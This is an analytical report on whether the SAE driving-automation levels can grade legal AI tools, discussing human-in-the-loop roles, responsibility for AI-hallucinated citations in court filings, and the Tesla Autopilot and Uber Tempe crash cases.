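# Applying the driving-automation levels to legal AI: human oversight and responsibility

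## The proposal to grade legal AI like self-driving cars

Engineers grade self-driving features on a six-level scale published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The scale, numbered J3016, runs from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the machine does all of it in all conditions. Several writers have proposed using it for legal natural language processing (NLP), meaning software that processes legal text, for example to search case law, review documents, draft filings, predict outcomes or score risk. They reason that anyone who knew a tool's level would also know what the human reviewer still has to do and who is responsible when the output is wrong.

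Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues present one academic version of the idea in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, a 2024 position paper in a computational linguistics journal. They report that 48% of UK law firms already used AI in some form in 2018. Courts have adopted AI more slowly. According to *Due Processing*, a 2026 commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank, only 17% of US state courts use generative AI, and 70% forbid their employees to use AI tools for court business.

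### The tools and the people who use them

Research tools find and summarise past decisions. A lawyer whose client slipped on a wet shop floor asks for rulings on wet floors and gets a list of cases with summaries. Drafting tools write first versions of documents, such as a motion asking the court for more time. Courts have drafting tools too. Thomson Reuters' *The judge's guide to AI adoption without compromising authority*, a vendor's guide, describes Frauke, a system at the Frankfurt District Court that extracts the details of air passenger claims and speeds up the drafting of judgments.

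Document review tools sort through more files than people could reasonably read. In a company takeover, the software might go through ten thousand contracts and flag those that let a customer cancel if the company changes owner. Outcome prediction tools estimate how a dispute will end, which can help a firm advise a client whether to settle. Risk scoring tools rate people. Valvoda and colleagues give the example of Equivant, a company whose product predicts how likely an offender is to re-offend. Officials use the predictions in parole and detention decisions.

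The two main professional users, lawyers and judges, answer to different people. A lawyer turns what a client wants (to avoid paying for an injury, say) into legal claims. The lawyer's central duty is to the client, but the lawyer also has professional obligations, including the duty not to mislead the court. A judge works for the state and owes the public a correct and fair decision. The judge decides which version of the facts to believe, applies the law to them and gives reasons. The losing side must accept the result unless a higher court changes it. In common law countries such as England, the US, Australia and India, the decision also binds judges in later cases with similar facts.

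So the same software error does more harm in a judgment than in a lawyer's brief. If a brief cites a case that does not exist, the other side or the judge may notice before the court rules, but once a judgment cites it, somebody has to appeal. Yet the R Street Institute points out that lawyers face sanctions and public embarrassment for AI-generated errors, while judges face few formal consequences.

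### What counts as a human in the loop

With a human *in* the loop, a person must contribute to or approve a system's output before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, a person supervises, and outputs take effect unless that person steps in. With a human *off* the loop, nobody reviews or oversees the process.

Runyon's *Generative AI in legal* gives two examples from court work. A law clerk who researches case law with AI and checks that the references are sound is in the loop. A clerk who watches an established process extract data for the case management system, and spot-checks the data, is on the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) illustrates the off-the-loop arrangement with a company whose software screens job applicants and rejects some without human review.

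Definitions of "in the loop" differ. The National Center for State Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) reserves the term for someone who actively checks and revises the output and makes the final decision. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including many people whom others would place "on the loop". They deliberately don't require that the person be good at the task, or even able to be, so someone who only rubber-stamps the output still counts. Their definition separates the question of whether a human is present from the question of whether that human can do anything useful, which policy tends to merge.

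Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, have a way of measuring the second. They model the whole arrangement as a computation that pauses at certain points to put a query to a human. A query is "real" if the human's answer could change the result; the power to halt everything does not count. The number of real queries then gives three types:

- With no real queries, the human does "trivial monitoring" and can only let the result through or stop it. A lawyer who may file a finished brief or bin it, but not alter it, is in this position.
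- With exactly one, at the very end, the human takes an "endpoint action", like a lawyer choosing among three finished versions.
- With more than one, and no limit fixed in advance, there is "involved interaction". The lawyer questions the tool, corrects it, and questions it again.

All three lawyers are in the loop, since no brief reaches the court without them. But the lawyer who can only file or discard the brief has no influence over what it says, and may have no way to check whether it is true. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction on safety grounds, because a person who steps in often has more chances to spot a problem before it reaches the final output.

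### Clear, diffuse and misplaced responsibility

False citations make a good test case, because language models sometimes produce them and because anyone with a case-law database can check them.

Responsibility is *clear* when one identified person or body had the duty, information, time and power to prevent an error, and is held accountable for it. Suppose a lawyer working alone asks a chatbot for precedents. She has a week and a good database to check them, but she files a brief that cites a nonexistent case, and the court fines her.

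Something similar happened in *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a wage dispute in a federal court in California. Maatman, Noelle and Underwood (2026), in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*, report that the plaintiff's counsel had used AI to generate case citations for a motion to approve a settlement. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered counsel to pay $250, struck the motion without leave to refile, and referred counsel to the court's committee on professional conduct.

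Responsibility is *diffuse* when several parties each hold some of the duty, information, time and power, so that none is clearly answerable for an error. For example, one lawyer generates the research with AI, another pastes it into the brief and a third signs the brief, each assuming that someone else has checked the citations. If a citation turns out to be false, each can blame the other two.

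*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in the Central District of California, came close to that. Two firms represented the plaintiff. According to the C.D. Cal. order (2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline containing the faulty research and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked it into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. The special master (a person appointed by the court to handle part of a case) imposed $31,100 on the two firms jointly and sanctioned no individual lawyer, the ABA Journal reports. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not single out one person whose job it had been to catch the error. The example is imperfect, because the firms did pay, and the individuals were spared partly because they had apologised and taken responsibility, according to the Daily Journal's *Law firms sanctioned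 for using AI to cite fake cases* (2025).

Responsibility is *misplaced* when an identified person has to answer for an error but lacked the information, time or power to prevent it. For example, a firm gives a junior lawyer ten minutes to approve a forty-page software-drafted brief that contains a false citation, and no access to the database that would expose it. The court sanctions the junior lawyer, whose name is on the filing.

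Elish (2019) gave this pattern its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after studying several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Chiodo and colleagues use the term human "scapegoating" in the same sense.

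Naming who is responsible is therefore not enough to make responsibility clear. Lawyers already have a rule that does this. The lawyer handling the case is responsible for the output, whether an AI model or a human researcher produced it, as a product director at the legal software company iManage told the Law Gazette. The rule applies equally to the solo lawyer with a week to spare and the junior with ten minutes, although only the solo lawyer could have done anything about the error.

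### What Valvoda and colleagues propose

Valvoda and colleagues discuss the driving levels in two paragraphs of a 21-page paper. In most of the rest, they argue against software taking over the work of judges in common law countries. The two paragraphs appear under "Lack of Accountability", one of three problems they call inherent, meaning that better software would not fix them. The other two are the centralisation of power and a more brittle legal system. They submitted the paper in January 2023, and what they say about the limits of language models is now dated, but their concern about accountability does not depend on those limits.

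Valvoda and colleagues argue that clients and the public know whom to challenge today because an identifiable human expert makes each legal decision. Software makes that person harder to identify, and partial automation is an especially complicated case, which they compare to driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, where the car helps with steering, braking and accelerating, they say that manufacturers usually deny responsibility for a crash. At Level 4, where the car can drive itself in some settings, such as on a highway, manufacturers accept responsibility. At Level 3, which lies in between, the car partly drives itself and a human must be ready to intervene. They find considerable uncertainty about responsibility at this level, since some drivers owe reduced damages and others escape liability. They suggest that applying the taxonomy to legal NLP "might be a useful method" for finding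 the pitfalls.

That is a cautious claim, and they build little on it. They define a Level 3 legal system in a single sentence, as one in which software automates some aspect of legal reasoning and humans monitor it for potential failures. This doesn't match the driving scale well. At Level 3 on the road, the system does the monitoring and the human waits to take over; if the human has to watch the whole time, the system is at Level 2. The slip matters because, if the risky arrangement in law is the one where a person must keep watching the software, the problem is at Level 2, where Valvoda and colleagues consider responsibility settled.

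The proposal compares a judge who consults a re-offending score, as in the US case *State v. Loomis*, to a driver at Level 1 or 2, because an identifiable human remains primarily responsible for the decision. According to the proposal, this offers little reassurance, since the defendant has no right to examine the tool and can only hope that the judge understands its errors and biases.

Overall, they regard automating lawyers, fully or partly, as "less problematic" than automating judges, and accountability is one reason. A law firm is liable for malpractice and has to keep its clients, so it can be held responsible if its software fails. A court faces no such market pressure. They also worry that a human in the loop, especially a judge, will overestimate the software and defer to it.

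Others had used the same scale earlier. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) published a proposal for seven levels of autonomy in legal reasoning software. *Pushing the Accelerator* (Seymour, 2021), a sponsored article by an executive at a document review company, placed the biggest gap between Levels 2 and 3, where the party in charge changes.

### The argument in three premises

Valvoda and colleagues never lay their reasoning out as a formal argument. Written out, it needs three premises:

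1. The driving levels sort systems by what the human has to do.
2. Responsibility for a failure follows the level.
3. The same criteria can sort legal tools.

If these hold, responsibility for legal AI becomes unclear at the middle levels, and a firm or a court could foresee the problem before anything went wrong.

Crootof and colleagues supply an objection to the claim about human roles when they warn, in a footnote, against confusing a system's capacity to run by itself with whether a human is in the loop. A Level 5 car can drive without help, but there may still be a human in the loop if the law gives its owner a reason to take the wheel. A level could therefore settle, at most, what the human is supposed to do. In a law office, a partner may read every line from a tool that could have filed the brief unaided, and two firms may file research that no one has read from a tool that plainly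 needed checking.

The claim that responsibility follows the level has weaker support than the paper suggests. For who pays at Level 3, Valvoda and colleagues rely on Ryan's *The Future of Transportation* (2019), which is a forecast. Ryan described 2025 as he imagined it from 2019, writing in the past tense. He started from a one-day workshop with 20 experts and revised the scenario after comments from more experts and the public. The court cases over Level 3 crashes are imagined, including one about a driver in Canberra who let the car crash in 2023 after ignoring a prompt to take the wheel. In the same scenario, manufacturers largely accept responsibility at Level 4. The pattern may still hold, but there is no evidence for it until somebody compares it with real crashes and statutes.

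Even a well-established link between automation level and responsibility in driving would not by itself show that the same link holds in law. In a car, responsibility can pass from the driver to the manufacturer as the level rises. Who would take it over from a lawyer is much less obvious, and Valvoda and colleagues leave open whether it should be the researchers who designed the system, the engineers who implemented it or the company that provides it. The two California cases also suggest that factors other than the level can blur responsibility. In both, lawyers used AI for research and filed the results without adequate checking, so any sensible scale would put them at about the same level. Yet responsibility was clear in one and close to diffuse in the other, and the visible difference was a handover between two firms. Two cases cannot refute a general claim that the level determines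 how clear responsibility is, but such a claim would have to explain why they differed.

The National Center for State Courts classifies uses of legal AI by the harm an error could do rather than by the driving criteria. Its guidance rates research as moderate risk, drafting as moderate to high, and tools that support a judge's decision as high. It rules out some uses altogether, even with humans in the loop, such as letting AI make the final decision on incarceration or housing. Under this approach, two tools that leave the human the same job can require very different amounts of care if one summarises cases for a memo and the other helps decide whether someone waits for trial in jail.

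## What the six driving levels define

The case for grading legal AI by the driving levels assumes that the levels sort systems by what the human has to do. SAE International defines the levels in J3016, which it first issued in 2014. This report uses the edition titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE wrote jointly with ISO, the international standards body. ISO's version (2021) has the same title and is technically equivalent. SAE revised J3016 again in September 2026, keeping Levels 0 to 5 and, judging by the new one-line descriptions, the boundaries between them.

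### Four questions that fix the level

J3016 grades a feature by its share of the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of driving. ISO lists the parts of this task: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights or the horn. The task excludes choosing the destination and the route, so a satnav automates none of it. A feature that acts only for a moment does not count either, so a car with automatic emergency braking can still be at Level 0.

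The levels differ on four questions. One is whether the driver or the feature steers and controls speed. At Level 1 the feature does one of the two, and from Level 2 up it does both.

The levels also define who watches the road and responds to it. Adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, reacts to the car in front, but it detects only what it needs for its own part of the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver has to watch for everything else. From Level 3, the system does all the watching.

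The *fallback* is what happens, and who must act, when something fails or the car leaves the conditions the feature can handle. Either a human takes over driving, or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", which *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) describes as a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

Those conditions, such as a type of road, an area or a time of day, make up the *operational design domain*. The last question is whether the domain is limited. Level 5 has no limits beyond those of a competent human driver.

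| Level and SAE's 2021 name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | Feature does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited | Driver |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Limited | Driver, who supervises |
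| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, after a request or an evident failure | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The six driving levels define only three human roles. At Levels 0, 1 and 2 the human is the driver, and the levels differ in how much the machine does. At Level 3 the human is on standby to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 the human is a passenger, and the levels differ in where the machine can drive. The SAE committee chair, interviewed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), divided the levels in the same way and rejected marketing terms such as "Level 2-plus" because there are no roles in between. The boundaries on either side of Level 3 therefore matter most for anyone who wants to know what the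 human has to do.

### One motorway drive at three levels

Suppose a woman is driving on a motorway in slow, dense traffic with an automation feature switched on. Two crashed cars block the lane ahead, and the feature cannot handle the obstruction.

At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road. If there is a crash ahead, the driver has to notice it and brake or steer around it. The car may give no warning, and a driver who is looking at her phone is neglecting her part of the driving. "Supervised automation" is a better name for this level than SAE's "partial driving automation" because it includes the driver's job of supervising.

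At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may be answering email while the system monitors the road. When the system detects a scene it cannot handle, it issues a *request to intervene*, a notice that she must take over. ISO uses a nearly identical crash as an example and says the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. She then takes the wheel and drives around the wreck.

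If the driver ignores the request to take over, the car may bring itself to a controlled stop in its lane. Some Level 3 features can also pull onto the hard shoulder if one is free. They are still not Level 4, because the system can't guarantee a safe outcome every time.

At Level 4, high automation, the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without human help. If it cannot get past a crash on the road, it puts on its hazard lights, pulls over and parks. The person inside could sleep through all of this, though she might choose to take the wheel to get home. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, distinguishes Levels 3 and 4 by why the car prompts the human to drive. At Level 3 the human may need to drive to maintain safety, and at Level 4 only to reach the destination.

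The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 depends on who watches the road, and the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on who provides the fallback. The second boundary is ambiguous because it depends on what counts as a safe enough stop. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses this ambiguity. A human driver who has a heart attack may stop in a live lane, because nobody can design humans to do otherwise. Engineers can design a car to do better, so an automated system has failed if it cannot get an otherwise working car into a suitable position. Warg and colleagues cite a refinement that treats the safety of a stop as a matter of degree, based on how risky the stopping place is, how often the car stops in such a place and how long it stays there.

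### The Level 3 legal system that is really at Level 2

Valvoda and colleagues define a Level 3 legal system in which humans "monitor the system for potential failures," which is the job of a Level 2 driver.

A Level 3 user has a lighter duty. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), which restates the J3016 definition, requires the user to be qualified and able to drive, and "receptive" to requests to intervene and to evident failures. In slides for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), SAE International drew the same contrast between the Level 2 driver, who detects objects and events, and the Level 3 driver, who detects alerts. A Level 3 user has to react to a chime but doesn't have to keep checking whether one is due.

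Valvoda and colleagues' wording has some merit, because a Level 3 user does have to catch some failures without a request. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, gives the example of a mechanical fault, for which the feature may issue no request. But this duty covers only "evident" failures. Even someone who is reading will feel a tyre burst, whereas a false citation in a brief looks like a real one until somebody looks it up, and looking up every citation is supervision.

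The difference changes where a law firm should expect trouble. If a lawyer must monitor a drafting tool, the danger is a plausible error that nothing prompts her to check, so she needs time and a case-law database. In a true Level 3 arrangement, the danger is in the handover. The tool may fail to detect that a task exceeds its limits, or it may alert a lawyer who no longer remembers the file. A firm that called its monitored tool "Level 3" might spend its money on better alerts, and its lawyers might wait for alerts instead of checking the drafts.

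If the monitored legal system belongs at Level 2, the kind of responsibility problem to expect also changes. Valvoda and colleagues' own account then implies that the human monitor is responsible. The main worry becomes misplaced rather than diffuse responsibility, because the monitor may not have been able to catch the error.

### What a level does not tell you

A level applies to a driving feature, and only while that feature is on. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) calls it a common misconception that the levels apply to the whole vehicle. On one trip, a car might use Level 1 cruise control on a country road, a Level 3 feature in a motorway jam and a Level 4 feature to park itself. The person in the driver's seat would be a driver, then a fallback-ready user, then a passenger, and would have to know which role she had at each moment.

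A level also depends on what the maker designed the driver and the feature to do, even if either fails to do it. SAE International defines a "role" as what the design expects of someone. In its example, a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver, although she is neglecting it. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote the 2018 edition, under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A feature can therefore be at Level 4 even if it performs badly, or at Level 2 even if it almost never needs help, provided its maker designed it for a driver who supervises.

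*Driving Automation Definitions* treats a stated level and domain as the developer's promise to the public. This reading is useful because the developer can break that promise. Responsibility is clear only when the same person has the duty to act and the information, time and power to do so. A level describes the task the designer has assigned to the human, so it establishes at most the duty. It doesn't show whether a particular person had the information, time and power to carry it out.

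A level is a technical description, not a legal finding. *AutoRally (2018)*, a paper on a robotic driving platform, reproduces SAE's early summary, which describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". J3016 imposes no requirements, as ANSI's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out. However, SAE says one purpose of J3016 is to help lawmakers decide what their rules cover, and Fernández Llorca calls it a de facto standard that more and more legal frameworks apply. Lawmakers can choose to attach liability to a level.

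### Do the levels mislead?

Canellas and Haga, who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, think the levels do damage. They start from the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention to the road. Canellas and Haga reply that crashes of this kind were foreseeable, because Level 2 gives people a job they do badly.

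They ask the reader to imagine a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. At some point your teammate may be unable to go on, and you will have to finish the work at once, without notice. If the team fails, it is entirely your fault.

Human-factors researchers call this leftover allocation, meaning that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human. At Level 2 the driver's remaining job is mostly to watch, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. A driver who only watches loses track of the situation and is then overloaded in an emergency. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes her less likely to look for signs of trouble. Over time she also loses the skill she would need to take over. Level 2 also requires her to judge when to switch the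 feature off, although much of what it is doing is hidden from her.

Canellas and Haga partly blame the levels. The levels' names describe only what the machine can do, and NHTSA adopted the levels as its own categories. Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, later wrote that he never meant it as "a prescription for designing automation".

Their evidence about human supervision is strong and rests on some 70 years of research. Their evidence about the effect of the levels is weaker, since they do not show that any manufacturer chose a design because of J3016. The Level 2 definition they quote does include the driver's duties, which are to supervise the system, intervene as necessary and decide when the feature should be on.

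The better version of their complaint is that J3016 assigns this work regardless of whether anyone can do it. For example, it defines the human as the driver at both Level 1 and Level 2. But someone who is steering has to look at the road, while someone who is only supervising, as at Level 2, can stop looking for quite a while before anything goes wrong.

Defenders of J3016 make a modest case for it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering*, the committee chair conceded that it is a convention and could have been different, but called it comprehensive and coherent, and said that people could not be having these arguments without it. The chair is not neutral, but *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of driving-automation taxonomies, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that J3016 fits its audience's understanding and needs poorly, but that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose.

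Fernández Llorca would keep the levels and spell out the human roles. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver assists the system, and above that the human is a passenger. Most of the criticism does not undermine the levels if they are read as a list of who is supposed to do what.

Some of the alternatives that Warg and colleagues review go further. The software company Zenseact uses only two categories, supervised and unsupervised functions. The safety researcher Philip Koopman also has a category for supervised automation, but he would restrict it to lane keeping and speed control on highways. He considers turning at an intersection too dangerous to leave to a machine with an ordinary driver as the backup. Koopman thus considers what the human can manage, which Canellas and Haga find missing from SAE's levels.

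### The 2026 revision

J3016 has itself moved towards describing the human's part. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community (2024)*, an SAE report, traces how it began as a technical vocabulary and expanded to recognise human roles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September revision, replaces the short names of Levels 1 to 5 with descriptions that include the human:

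- Level 2 now involves "continual driver supervision", with intervention when needed.
- At Level 3, human driving is needed "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".
- At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. It repeats that a level reflects the expected role, not actual performance, and states that J3016 is not a safety standard. ISO has marked its 2021 version for revision.

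The new wording deals with the complaint that the names leave out the human. It would also have made Valvoda and colleagues' mistake harder to make, since "continual driver supervision" now appears in the description of Level 2. It does not resolve the question, which Canellas and Haga discuss, of whether a driver can actually supervise continually, for example during an hour on a dull motorway.

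## Who answers for a crash at each driving level

The argument for grading legal AI assumes that responsibility for a failure depends on the level of automation. Valvoda and colleagues took this idea from Ryan, whose forecast is detailed enough to compare with later events. Ryan wrote that the driver had always been clearly responsible in law at Levels 0 to 2, and that the uncertainty began at Level 3. He imagined some manufacturers keeping their cars at Level 3 so that the driver would stay accountable.

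After a crash, a prosecutor can charge somebody with a crime, a civil court can order somebody to pay the victims, and a regulator can take a company's cars off the road. These consequences may fall on different parties.

### Level 2: Tesla and its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, so it is a Level 2 feature. If Ryan's pattern held, a driver who stopped watching and crashed would be solely responsible.

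On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and left the larger share with McGee. Tesla owes about $243 million, because the jury awarded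 $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which exist to punish a defendant.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and objects to any legal duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That would leave about $128 million in punitive damages.

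Another brief on Tesla's side comes close to Ryan's view of Level 2. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the driver, McGee, had a duty to watch the road, and Tesla had a separate duty to design and sell a reasonably safe product. Both could fail in their duties, and one's failure would not excuse the other's.

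Other Autopilot cases have ended differently. In October 2023 a jury in Riverside County, California, cleared Tesla over a crash that killed Micah Lee, the owner of a Model 3. In April 2024 Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, whose death Canellas and Haga discuss, so no jury divided the fault. The driving level was the same in all three cases. The juries heard different evidence about what the car and the driver did, and no one could have predicted Tesla's share of the fault from the level.

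### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental system that it hoped would one day drive without a human. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber instructed its operators to watch the road and the system, to take over in an emergency, and to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. These are the duties of a Level 2 driver, although Uber was developing the car for a higher level.

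The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
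| 5.2 to 2.5 | The system reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. |
| 1.5 | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | The system predicts that a bicycle will be fully in its path. It is too late to steer around it, so the system registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second. It gives no warning. |
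| About 1 | Vasquez looks up at the road. |
| 0.2 | The system sounds its first warning and starts a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |
| 0.7 after impact | Vasquez brakes. |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as if she were standing still. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

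Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system used the second to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator to the emergency. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

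At about 40 mph, a car covers some 12 feet in 0.2 seconds. Nobody could have used that warning to save Herzberg.

The NTSB concluded, however, that Vasquez would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force without the warning if she had been watching the road. The in-car camera showed her looking down for long periods towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

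Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

#### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

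The Tempe crash shows how a company can unintentionally put an employee in Elish's moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for the system's failure. Uber's engineers limited the car's emergency braking and made the operator the main protection in an emergency. The company then asked her to watch, alone, a system that usually needed no help, and did little to check that she was watching, yet the crash looked like her fault.

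Still, Vasquez does not fit the idea perfectly. She had a duty to watch, and she probably would have had the time and power to act if she had done so, so calling her a scapegoat would understate her responsibility.

Uber also required operators to report unusual events through a tablet on the centre console. Suppose an operator had been entering such a report when Herzberg stepped into the road. She would have been looking at the tablet because her job required it, and her only warning would have come 0.2 seconds before impact. Convicting her would have been a clearer case of misplaced responsibility.

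The better criticism of the real outcome is that the prosecution dealt with Vasquez's failure and left Uber's choices to the civil settlement and to the changes Uber made afterwards. The NTSB described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber could have foreseen this distraction and had far more power than Vasquez to prevent it. It could have kept Volvo's braking on, made the system sound an alert when it registered the emergency, or monitored its operators' eyes.

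### Taking back control, and taking the blame

Vasquez's inattention was unusually long, but inattention is common among drivers who supervise automation. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on drivers who must take over from automation. The paper reports, as Canellas and Haga do, that supervising drivers lose track of the situation. They need time to understand it again, and a sudden failure may not leave them enough. Some turn to their phones, while others keep their eyes on the road but let their minds wander because watching a car drive itself is monotonous.

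Crash reports from China fit this account only loosely. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving accounted for 28.7% of contributing factors in crashes involving low-level automated vehicles and 9.8% in crashes involving other vehicles. Speeding and fatigue were also more common in the crashes involving automated vehicles, so the drivers of those vehicles may simply have taken more risks. The figures also depend on what journalists chose to report.

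In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) tested whether people make allowances for this when they assign blame. Participants read stories about a car with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who was supposed to correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated each driver's blame and causal role on a scale from 0 to 100.

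In the "bad intervention" stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made the mistake, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In the "missed intervention" stories, the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, as in Tempe. Here participants blamed the human more, in all five studies:

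| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame on the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The first study also shows where the gap comes from. Replacing a machine supervisor with a human one lowered the blame participants gave the driving machine by about 11 points, from 68 to 57.2, for exactly the same behaviour.

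The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. In the national sample, which is the best guide to public opinion, respondents blamed both sides heavily and almost equally. They gave the machine roughly 66 points of blame and the human only 2.6 more. Awad and Levine fear that juries would let carmakers off too lightly when both human and machine fail. The 17-point gaps support that fear much better than the 2.6-point gap. The Miami jury, which heard a full trial rather than reading a paragraph, awarded $243 million in damages against Tesla.

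The experiments varied who drives and who supervises, so their results don't measure the SAE levels. An earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), labelled the car with a machine driver and a human supervisor as Level 3 and gave Autopilot as the example. That label is wrong because constant monitoring belongs to Level 2, and Valvoda and colleagues make the same mistake. The published article drops the level labels and describes only who drives and who supervises.

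Beckers and colleagues asked more directly whether people excuse a driver who could not have coped. They divided 250 participants equally among five stories. In each story, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. The stories differed in whether the driver had been fully attentive, briefly distracted or distracted for longer, and in whether the driver had chosen to do something else, such as looking for a podcast, or their mind had wandered.

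Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware and therefore less able to take over, but they still blamed the driver. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver. They did not hold drivers less responsible for being less able to take over, and they blamed drivers whose minds had wandered no less than those who chose to look away.

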